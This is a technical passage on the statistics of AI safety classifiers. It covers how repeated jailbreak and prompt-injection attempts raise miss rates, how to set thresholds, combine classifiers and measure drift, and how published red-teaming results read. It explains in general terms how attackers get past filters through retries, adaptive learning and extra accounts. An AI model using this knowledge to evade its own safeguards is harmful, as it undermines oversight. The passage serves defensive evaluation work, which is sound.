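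*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, gives the general reason for the pattern. By Jensen's inequality, putting an average success probability into the formula for independent attempts can overstate the average result when the items differ. Independence is therefore a cautious assumption for an operator who knows the average miss rate, provided that attackers don't learn from their failures. Some aims can still be very exposed even though the average is lower. Under Beta(0.1, 99.9), about 2.4% of aims have a success probability above 1%, and at least one of 1,000 attempts at any of those would almost certainly succeed.

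### Thresholds that allow for retries

To set a threshold, it helps to model scores instead of outcomes. In the running example, the score of an attempt at a harmful aim can be written as

score = 4 + A + E,

where A is the same for every attempt at that aim and E is noise that changes with each attempt. Both are normal with mean 0, and their variances are ρ and 1 − ρ, so single attempts still follow N(4,1). An attempt passes with probability Φ((t − 4 − A)/√(1 − ρ)). Like the beta model, this gives each aim its own success probability, but here the probability depends on the threshold. The scores of two attempts at the same aim have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent attempts and 1 for completely dependent ones.

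Suppose the operator wants a 1,000-attempt miss rate of 1%. If attempts are independent, each may pass with a probability of only 0.001%. The threshold has to be −0.26, where the filter blocks 60% of benign requests. If they are completely dependent, the threshold can stay at 1.67, where it blocks 4.7%. This table gives the threshold for a 1% n-attempt miss rate, with the share of benign requests blocked in brackets:

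| Attempts | Independent | ρ = 0.9 | Completely dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 (4.7%) | 1.67 (4.7%) | 1.67 (4.7%) |
| 10 | 0.91 (18%) | 1.26 (10%) | 1.67 (4.7%) |
| 100 | 0.28 (39%) | 0.98 (16%) | 1.67 (4.7%) |
| 1,000 | −0.26 (60%) | 0.75 (23%) | 1.67 (4.7%) |

Retries help an attacker considerably even when most of the variation is shared. With ρ = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, but the lowest of 1,000 draws is typically 3.2 standard deviations below average. Retrying 1,000 times therefore has the same effect as an attack that lowers the score by about 1. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold would have to be −0.05, which is hardly better than if the attempts were independent.

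An operator can estimate ρ by having red-teamers make several attempts at each of many aims and comparing the variation within aims with the variation between them. Overestimating ρ is dangerous. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.75 because ρ seems to be 0.9, but ρ is actually 0.5, the 1,000-attempt miss rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

### Dependence in published attack tests

Some of the best public data on repeated attempts come from tests of prompt injection. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 13.

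Earlier models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives them for one and 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column below is the number of independent attempts that would have produced the measured rate:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent | Equivalent independent attempts |
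|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | 21 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% | 7 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 33% | 67% | 70 |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% | 14 |

In the last row, the successes all came from one of the 14 scenarios. That scenario had about 15 successes in 200 attempts, or 7.5%, while the other 13 had none. The average of 0.54% across all 14 therefore understates the rate for that scenario and overstates it for the others.

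A test with few attempts may not reveal the dependence between attempts. After ten attempts, Opus 4.5 had failed 33.6% of the time, close to the 38% that independence would predict. The large gap appeared only at 100 attempts, after most of the easy cases had failed.

The Beta–Binomial model can extend such results to more attempts. A beta distribution with α of about 0.21 and β of about 38 matches both coding figures for Opus 5 and predicts that about half the scenarios would fail within 1,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, nearly all the scenarios would fail. With only 40 scenarios, the estimate of either parameter could be far off.

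The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming text, the success rate per attempt against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The rise may be due to chance, but an operator worried about persistent attackers should still look first at the number of scenarios.

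### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing every harmful request 1,000 times is expensive, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from fewer attempts. The obvious method estimates each request's success probability, p, from its own results and uses 1 − (1 − p)^n to predict the chance of at least one success in n attempts. This fails for requests with no successes in testing, because it estimates p as zero. A request with a true probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The method would then predict no successes in 1,000 attempts, although the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is below 1%.

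Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests together. They tested 159 harmful requests with all 12 combinations of three automated attack tools, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

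Feng and colleagues use the approximation that, when the number of attempts n is large, the share of requests with no success yet shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). The share after N attempts is then roughly the share after n attempts multiplied by (n/N)^α. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one combination, 75.2% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, compared with their prediction of 74.3% and the obvious method's 63.4%. Their worst prediction was 6 points too low.

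The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than predicting the failures of a good filter. It extrapolated only tenfold, and at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in every combination. The approximation also requires n to be much larger than β, and β was usually below 2 in these tests. With Beta(0.1, 99.9), extrapolating from the correct rate at 100 attempts gives 26% at 1,000 instead of 21%. The paper's correction adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both attempt counts, which gives 21%.

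Feng and colleagues also write that risk grows quickly with the number of attempts when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly for large n. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of requests without a success by 21% when α is 0.1 and by only 2% when α is 0.01.

A beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds. To allow for requests that never do, the paper assumes that a share π of requests has a success probability of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Operators should be wary of relying on that limit, because they can't tell from 1,000 failures whether a request is impossible or succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

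*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model and explains why a common alternative performs badly. That alternative fits a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the success rates for small numbers of attempts and extends it to larger numbers. These success rates are estimated from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some are much less precise than others. The true curve may also become straight only when the number of attempts is far beyond the data.

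Kazdan and colleagues recommend spending more of the testing budget on requests that have not yet succeeded. For a simpler estimator than their own, they derive how many attempts each request should get if its success probability p were known. This number is proportional to √[p(1 − p)^(2n−1)], where n is the number of attempts being forecast, and is highest at p = 1/(2n). For a forecast of 1,000 attempts, requests that succeed about once in 2,000 tries should therefore get the most testing. A request that succeeds half the time is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts, so testing it further adds almost nothing to the forecast.

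The number of different requests matters too. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted mixtures of beta distributions to language models' answers to mathematics and science questions. They used five attempts per question to predict two measures of success over 60 attempts. The average error was 1.4 percentage points on a set of 3,600 questions, but 4.8 and 6.6 points on collections with 30 to 53 questions per test. The collections also differed in difficulty and in the models tested, which may explain part of the gap. On one set of 30 questions, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

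Tironi and colleagues advise against using the model once there are at least n attempts per item. If s of b attempts succeeded, the probability that n of them chosen at random include a success is

1 − C(b − s, n)/C(b, n),

which is an unbiased estimate for that item. With two successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimated 100-attempt success rate is 19%.

### Graders and attempt budgets

Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded, and mistakes in grading accumulate in the same way as misses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, without any attempt at disguise, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When they asked once, none of three graders counted a single success. They then asked for 100 answers to each request and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was:

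| Grader | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a written scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal review by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some answers that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent, so the first figure greatly exaggerates the danger. Even the lowest figure is far above zero, and the model produced these answers at a common default randomness setting. The model is too old for us to infer much about current systems from these percentages, but a single refusal is as weak evidence about a newer model as it is about this one.

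Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, independently each time, it would mark 39.5% of requests as successful after 50 attempts, even if no answer was harmful. Over 100 attempts, an error rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the Qwen grader's 50%. Errors probably explain only a small part of that figure, because the informal review agreed with most of the grader's verdicts. But an operator who measures a low n-attempt miss rate should have people check every apparent success before counting it.

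The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. In the main test on another small model, Vicuna-7B, one attack could generate up to 25 answers per request and succeeded on 64% of requests, while a second could generate only one and succeeded on 32%. When both could generate up to five, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal without changing the rules, in which one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

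### Attackers who learn

All of these models assume that the chance of success at a given aim stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use the results of earlier attempts. A person who learns from each refusal may do better over time, in which case even the formula for independent attempts can understate the risk. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every attempt. After 100 attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 45%, compared with 9.5% if the chance stayed at 0.1%.

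Learning also makes a rate per query hard to interpret. When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack an intermediate two-stage version of their system, the attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the rate for the single classifier it replaced. Yet the average time to find one was shorter, at 33 hours. Most of those queries were steps in a long search, so it would be misleading to treat each as an independent attempt with about a 1 in 114,000 chance of success. Experts working outside the paid programme also found ways to unlock most of the forbidden topics, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

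The hours of skilled work needed to get past a filter are a more useful measure of its resistance to determined attackers than the number of queries, and an operator should report both. If one person finds wording that works for many harmful requests and shares it, other people can succeed on their first attempt.

Tests can also overstate how often real attackers would succeed. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test had trained on the same 40 scenarios, although against earlier models. Anthropic describes the set-up as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they will face and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

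### Related test prompts

Dependence also reduces the amount of evidence in a test set. Teams often write a few templates and fill in different details to produce a large number of prompts. If a filter catches one prompt from a template, it will probably catch the others, so each additional one adds little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For groups of m prompts whose outcomes have a correlation of r within each group,

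design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, m is 50. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, and the 1,000 prompts are worth about 64 independent ones. If the filter catches all 1,000, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of 0.3% when the prompts are treated as independent. With an effective sample of 64, the bound is roughly 4.6%.

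Writing more prompts from the same 20 templates hardly helps. If outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many prompts the team writes. Spreading 1,000 prompts evenly over 200 templates raises it to about 455.

An evaluation that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1 has this structure. It tests for influence operations, such as running networks of fake online personas, and according to Anthropic it uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If r were 0.3, the 160 conversations would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher because the scenarios differ widely, or lower because a simulated user writes each conversation from scratch.

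The same correction applies to benign calibration sets. If 10,000 requests come from 500 users who each sent 20, and false positives for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 3,400. The sample-size guarantees described earlier assume independent examples, so an operator who relies on them should take one request from each user. If that leaves too few requests, the operator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole users or templates instead of single requests.

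### False positives over a session

An honest user who sends many requests also gives the filter many chances to make a mistake. If the false positive rate is 0.05% per exchange and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 exchanges is

1 − 0.9995^100 = 4.9%.

The 0.05% is the refusal rate of the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built. At the previous system's rate of 0.38%, 32% of such sessions would have contained at least one refusal. Even at 0.05%, an AI agent that goes through 1,000 exchanges to complete a task would encounter at least one refusal 39% of the time. Fable 5's fallback rate is per session, so it also reflects the chance of a fallback accumulating over many exchanges.

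Limiting false alarms to 1% of 100-exchange sessions would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per exchange. In the running example, this means raising the threshold from 3.29 to 3.72, which increases the miss rate for a single attempt from 24% to 39%. The threshold therefore needs to be higher to limit false alarms in long sessions but lower to catch repeated attacks.

False alarms cluster, so they affect fewer sessions than they would if they were independent. Suppose the false positive rate still averages 0.05% but varies across users according to a Beta(0.005, 9.995) distribution. Only 1.2% of 100-exchange sessions then have any false alarms, but those sessions average about four each. A few users therefore find the service nearly unusable, while most never notice the filter.

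One false alarm can also lead to another. The help page for Anthropic's Fable models warns that a user who switches back to Fable after a fallback may trigger the safeguards again if the original request is still in the conversation. It advises editing the message before retrying. This helps honest users recover from a false alarm, but a filter that lets them retry freely also lets attackers edit and retry.

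### Limiting the number of attempts

Limiting retries can do more than changing the threshold. If attempts in the running example are independent, reducing their number from 1,000 to ten lets the operator raise the threshold from −0.26 to 0.91 while keeping the n-attempt miss rate at 1%. The share of benign requests blocked falls from 60% to 18%.

Account-level review sets such a limit indirectly. Suppose each attempt passes with probability p, and each failure leads the operator to close the account with probability d. The attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability

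p / (p + d − pd).

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of success, an attacker who keeps trying has a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is closed if one failure in 100 closes it, and a 1% chance if one in ten does. Without closures, an attacker who never gives up would eventually succeed.

An account review needs a higher threshold than the filter. At a threshold of 1.67, a user who sends 100 benign requests has nearly five of them blocked on average, so closing accounts after a few blocks would drive out ordinary users. The operator could instead block at 1.67 but count only scores of 3 or more towards a review. If three such scores close an account, an honest user with 100 requests has about a 0.04% chance of losing the account, while an attacker has a 3.5% chance of getting an attempt through before the account is closed. These figures assume independent scores, but false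 alarms cluster. A biologist could easily reach three such scores, so a person should look at the account before closing it.

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. With 20 accounts, the attacker's chance of success in this example rises from 3.5% to 51%. The operator needs to link accounts, for instance by shared payment details or similar requests, or make new accounts harder to open.

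A rate limit slows attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds. At 50 requests a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days instead of perhaps an hour. The delay helps mainly if reviewers use it to find the attacker or fix the weakness. A limit low enough to hinder an attacker may also interrupt an honest customer's automated work, so an operator might slow only accounts with several recent flags.

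If refused requests are charged for, attackers pay for every attempt. At 5 cents per attempt and a 0.1% chance of passing, the first success would cost $50 on average. That would hardly stop a determined individual, but it makes automated attacks across thousands of aims expensive. If the chance of passing varies across aims as Beta(0.1, 99.9), the average number of attempts needed is infinite, because many aims have almost no chance of passing. An attacker who can't tell these from the easier ones may spend a great deal on them.

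Honest users also pay for false positives, which is probably why Anthropic charges for requests blocked at the outset only in certain categories. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest user would pay for a wrong refusal once in every 2,000 requests, while an attacker would pay for nearly every attempt.

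## Combining several classifiers and their thresholds

A second classifier can catch harmful requests that the first one misses, or check the requests that the first one flags before the system refuses them. In a parallel system, every classifier scores every request and any one of them can block it. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute scores every request and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to block them. How much either arrangement helps depends on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

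### Two classifiers that each miss 2%

Suppose two classifiers each miss 2% of harmful requests. A parallel system misses a request only if both classifiers do. If their errors are independent, that happens for 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of harmful requests. If they always fail together, the system misses 2% and the second classifier adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that see the same input:

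share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)],

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the system's miss rate from 0.04% to 0.24%.

A two-stage cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so it misses every harmful request that either stage misses. If each stage misses 2% of harmful requests, the cascade misses 2% when both stages miss the same requests, 3.96% when their misses are independent, and 4% when they never miss the same request.

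The parallel system catches more harmful requests than the cascade, but it also produces more false positives. If each classifier independently flags 2% of benign requests, the parallel system blocks 3.96% of them and the cascade blocks 0.04%.

| Correlation between errors | Parallel misses, or cascade false positives | Cascade misses, or parallel false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
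| 0.1 | 0.24% | 3.76% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 2.98% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Two classifiers' misses can be more or less correlated than their false positives. For example, both might miss harmful text that is disguised in the same way, but raise false alarms over different harmless words.

### Choosing the two thresholds together

In a cascade, the second stage sees only the requests that the first stage flags. It can clear a false positive, so that error usually wastes only some compute, but it can't catch a harmful request that the first stage missed. The first threshold should therefore be low, though how low depends on the second threshold.

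Suppose the classifier in the running example is expensive, and the operator puts a cheaper one in front of it whose harmful scores average 3 instead of 4. The two classifiers' errors are independent, and the operator wants to refuse at most 0.1% of benign requests. Each row of this table uses the whole of that allowance:

| Benign requests sent to stage two | Harmful requests missed by stage one | Stage-two threshold | Harmful requests missed in total |
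|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 1.28 | 25% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 2.05 | 11% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 2.33 | 8.8% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 2.58 | 9.1% |
| 100% (no first stage) | 0% | 3.09 | 18% |

An operator who has enough compute to run the more compute-intensive classifier on 10% of traffic would miss about half as many harmful requests as with that classifier alone. Raising that share beyond about 13% would increase misses, even with unlimited compute, because the second stage would receive more benign requests and its threshold would have to rise to stay within the limit on refusals. The reduction in misses depends on the noise in the two scores being independent. If the scores shared all their noise, the cascade that sends on 10% would miss 18% of harmful requests, although it would still save most of the compute.

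With real classifiers, the operator can run both on the same labelled examples and try every pair of thresholds. Among the pairs within the limit on refusals or compute, the operator picks the one with the fewest misses and measures its error rates on fresh examples. In Anthropic's 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues searched this way for the pair of thresholds for parallel input and output classifiers that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within three limits on false positives. Two of the limits were rises of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals.

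The limits have to apply to the whole system because false positives add up. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) splits a long interaction into chunks and has one threshold for the user's requests and another for the assistant's output. It flags the interaction if any chunk crosses its threshold, so each chunk adds another chance of a false positive, as each repeated check on a long answer does.

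Kramár and colleagues put two thresholds on the first stage, a probe. Requests that score below the lower threshold are allowed, those above the upper one are blocked, and the rest go to a language model. To choose the thresholds, they start with the language model deciding every request, then move the thresholds inward from the two ends of the probe's score range. At each step they move whichever threshold adds the least error for each language-model call saved. With about 8% of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped. The language model doesn't check requests above the upper threshold, so that threshold has to be high to limit false positives.

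Kramár and colleagues also consider switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, which lets an operator hit an exact compute budget. They warn that attackers could exploit the randomness by retrying, and show that randomizing is never necessary to achieve the lowest error.

### Averaging the scores

An operator who can run both classifiers on the same request can also average their scores and apply one threshold to the average. Suppose two classifiers both have the running example's distributions and make independent errors. If the operator allows 0.1% of benign requests to be blocked, the best equal thresholds for each rule give these results:

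| Rule | Threshold | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 3.09 | 18% |
| Block if either score is high enough | 3.29 | 5.7% |
| Block if both scores are high enough | 1.86 | 3.2% |
| Block if the average is high enough | 2.19 | 0.5% |

Averaging does better because it uses the value of each score, while the other rules use only whether each score is above a threshold. A request that scores 1.5 and 3.2 gets past both of the two-threshold rules, but its average of 2.35 is enough to block it. If the classifiers' errors are independent, each score s multiplies the odds of harm by e^(4s−8), so the combined effect of the two scores depends only on their sum.

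The advantage of averaging shrinks as the classifiers' errors become more correlated. If the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.5, the average misses 6.3% of harmful requests, and at 0.9 it misses 16%. Adding a different kind of classifier can therefore help more than adding a better one of the same kind.

Cunningham and colleagues combined a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations, with a text classifier, which is a separate language model. On recorded jailbreaks, averaging their log-odds stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also outperformed the average of two text classifiers, which took more compute to run. The probe's ranking of the attacks correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

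The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which favours the combinations. The bias is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were a parallel system, in which one classifier read the prompt and another read the response. Sharma and colleagues measured the contribution of each on a sample of prompts from red-teamers. With safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other defenses. To tell whether the two classifiers' errors were independent, we would also need the output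 classifier's success rate without the input classifier.

The risk from a well-made attack is higher than even 0.5%. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of these prompts, probably because many red-teamers changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filter.

The version meant for deployment raised compute by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic reported that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

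In the best-known red-teaming test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the result is weak evidence about the miss rate of a filter with a practical threshold. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week. After 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it, four had answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The public test showed that the system could be beaten, but it did not measure how often an ordinary harmful request would get through.

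### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it and updated both models, which cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all the traffic, while the larger one processed only a tenth.

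To save much more compute, the researchers needed a first stage that used almost none. A linear probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe:

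| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The strongest argument for the final system is that it uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The paper also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point rise measured in 2025. The drop is about a third when the baseline is the rebuilt version of the old design in the table, and the two systems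 in between refused less than the final one.

### Red-teaming counts and the miss rate

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. That is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on only one vulnerability. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the old one, it would still do at least this much better about one time in seven. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight target questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

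These counts don't measure the miss rate. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack that reliably got answers to only three questions would not appear in the table. The number of queries is also a poor denominator, because it includes every query, harmful or not, from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The classifiers could therefore miss several per cent of individual harmful requests and still show only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

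Failing to find a universal jailbreak shows that one was hard to find in the time available. One may still exist, since outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

A test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges comes closer to measuring a miss rate. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. The attacks came from people whose work was not in the training data, which makes the test fairer. But nobody had designed the attacks to beat this probe, and the test counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came after harmful text had appeared.

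### The cybersecurity safeguard in Fable 5.1

Anthropic uses a similar cascade to screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and escalates anything it identifies as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

The first stage here detects a topic, whereas the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ detects harm. Most requests from security professionals should therefore reach the second stage, whose threshold and safety margin determine how many of them the system blocks. The first stage is more likely to miss requests that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

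Anthropic trained the classifiers on forbidden exchanges, on variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and on attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents. To test the safeguards, it let an automated attacker make up to 400 calls per task, learn which were blocked, and try something else from an earlier point. The tasks included building ransomware and stealing data, and an automatic check determined whether the attacker had succeeded. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This test covers the whole system, including the way the two stages fail together, but it measures success after many adaptive calls, so it doesn't give a miss rate for a single request.

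### Measuring whether errors coincide

To learn whether two classifiers miss the same requests, an operator should run both on the same harmful examples at the thresholds they will use. The most useful figure is the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses. Suppose each misses 20 of 1,000 independent harmful examples, and six of those misses are shared. The second classifier catches 70% of what the first misses, and a parallel system would miss 0.6% of the harmful examples. That is 15 times the 0.04% expected from independent errors, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.29. With only 20 misses, the true share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses, estimated here at 30%, could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The operator needs a separate comparison on benign requests to measure how far the false positives overlap.

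A correlation across all scores, like the one Cunningham and colleagues report, takes fewer examples to estimate than a count of shared misses. But it can't replace that count, because two classifiers can rank obvious attacks differently and still miss the same disguised ones.

Attacking each classifier separately and comparing which harmful aims succeed does not show whether the classifiers miss the same prompts, because each attack uses different prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small, old model, using 100 harmful aims. They also ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, and success on each aim had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation, so the correlations were not evidence that any two shared a weakness. Much of the agreement arose because some aims were easier to achieve than others.

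When Alotaibi and Ahmed instead ran the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, two of them had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. The researchers therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

Even careful tests of separate classifiers may not predict how well they work together. One analysis excluded the strongest safeguard, a classifier that blocked nearly everything. The separate results for the other six suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all of them, but 57% did when the attacker targeted the six together. A shared fault in the surrounding software can also make a good combination fail. When red-teamers attacked the early prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a bug let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

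False refusals were even harder to predict. At least one of the seven safeguards, tested separately, led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. If the safeguards' errors had been independent, the expected number would have been 81. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had led the model to refuse on its own, because two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the instructions the model received.

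## When scores shift after the threshold is set

Even if an operator measures a filter's error rates on plenty of good examples, those rates may change later. The score distributions can shift while the threshold stays the same, because new users arrive, developers replace the model, the company rewrites its policy, or people adapt to the filter.

### Where shifts come from

If a university adopts a chatbot, students send it chemistry homework questions, which raise benign scores. Honest users also learn which words set off the filter and avoid them, which lowers benign scores. Attackers avoid those words too, which lowers harmful scores. If they lower the average harmful score in the running example from 4 to 3, the miss rate at a threshold of 2 rises from 2.3% to 15.9%.

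A policy change can do more damage without changing any scores. Suppose a company forbids a kind of request it used to allow. These requests make up 0.1% of traffic, and their scores follow N(2,1). A million requests now include 1,100 harmful ones instead of 100, and at a threshold of 2 the filter misses about 500 of them, or 46%.

Changing the underlying model can shift scores when the filter reads the model's responses or internal activations. In ten of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons of model updates, the false positive rate at least doubled under the old 1% threshold. In another, it fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. Users would have noticed the filter interfering less, but not the drop in detection.

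### How much a small shift matters

Suppose that benign scores in the running example rise by 0.3 on average. Alternatively, suppose that their average stays at 0 but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2. The false positive rate changes as follows:

| Threshold | Before | Average up by 0.3 | Standard deviation up to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
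| 3 | 0.14% | 0.35% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.011% | 0.043% |

The rise of 0.3 doubles the false positive rate at a threshold of 2 and multiplies it by 2.6 at a threshold of 3. The proportional increase is larger for stricter targets because the normal curve falls more steeply farther from its centre. A wider spread affects strict targets even more, multiplying the rate by about 13 at a threshold of 4. Similarly, a fall of 0.3 in harmful scores would double the miss rate at a threshold of 2 and multiply it by 2.6 at a threshold of 1.

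Changes in the average and standard deviation of benign scores explain most of the change in the false positive rate after the model updates. When Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the new average and standard deviation, they reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons. The operator can therefore check for trouble by rescoring stored benign prompts after an update. In a separate set of comparisons, an estimate based on the average and standard deviation detected 92% of damaging updates and cleared 90% of the others, while a check on the area under the ROC curve detected 2% of the damaging updates.

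Resetting the threshold using the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target. This works for a new model because the requests haven't changed. It doesn't help with new kinds of request or measure misses.

### Outcomes nobody sees

People complain when a filter blocks them by mistake, but not when it lets through a harmful answer they wanted. Reviewers mostly read flagged requests, so they rarely see misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that the number of blocks doesn't reveal misses either, because the harm that gets through looks like ordinary passed traffic. When attackers lower the average harmful score from 4 to 3 at a threshold of 2, flags per million requests fall from about 22,846 to 22,832. That drop is hard to detect because chance alone typically changes the number by about 150.

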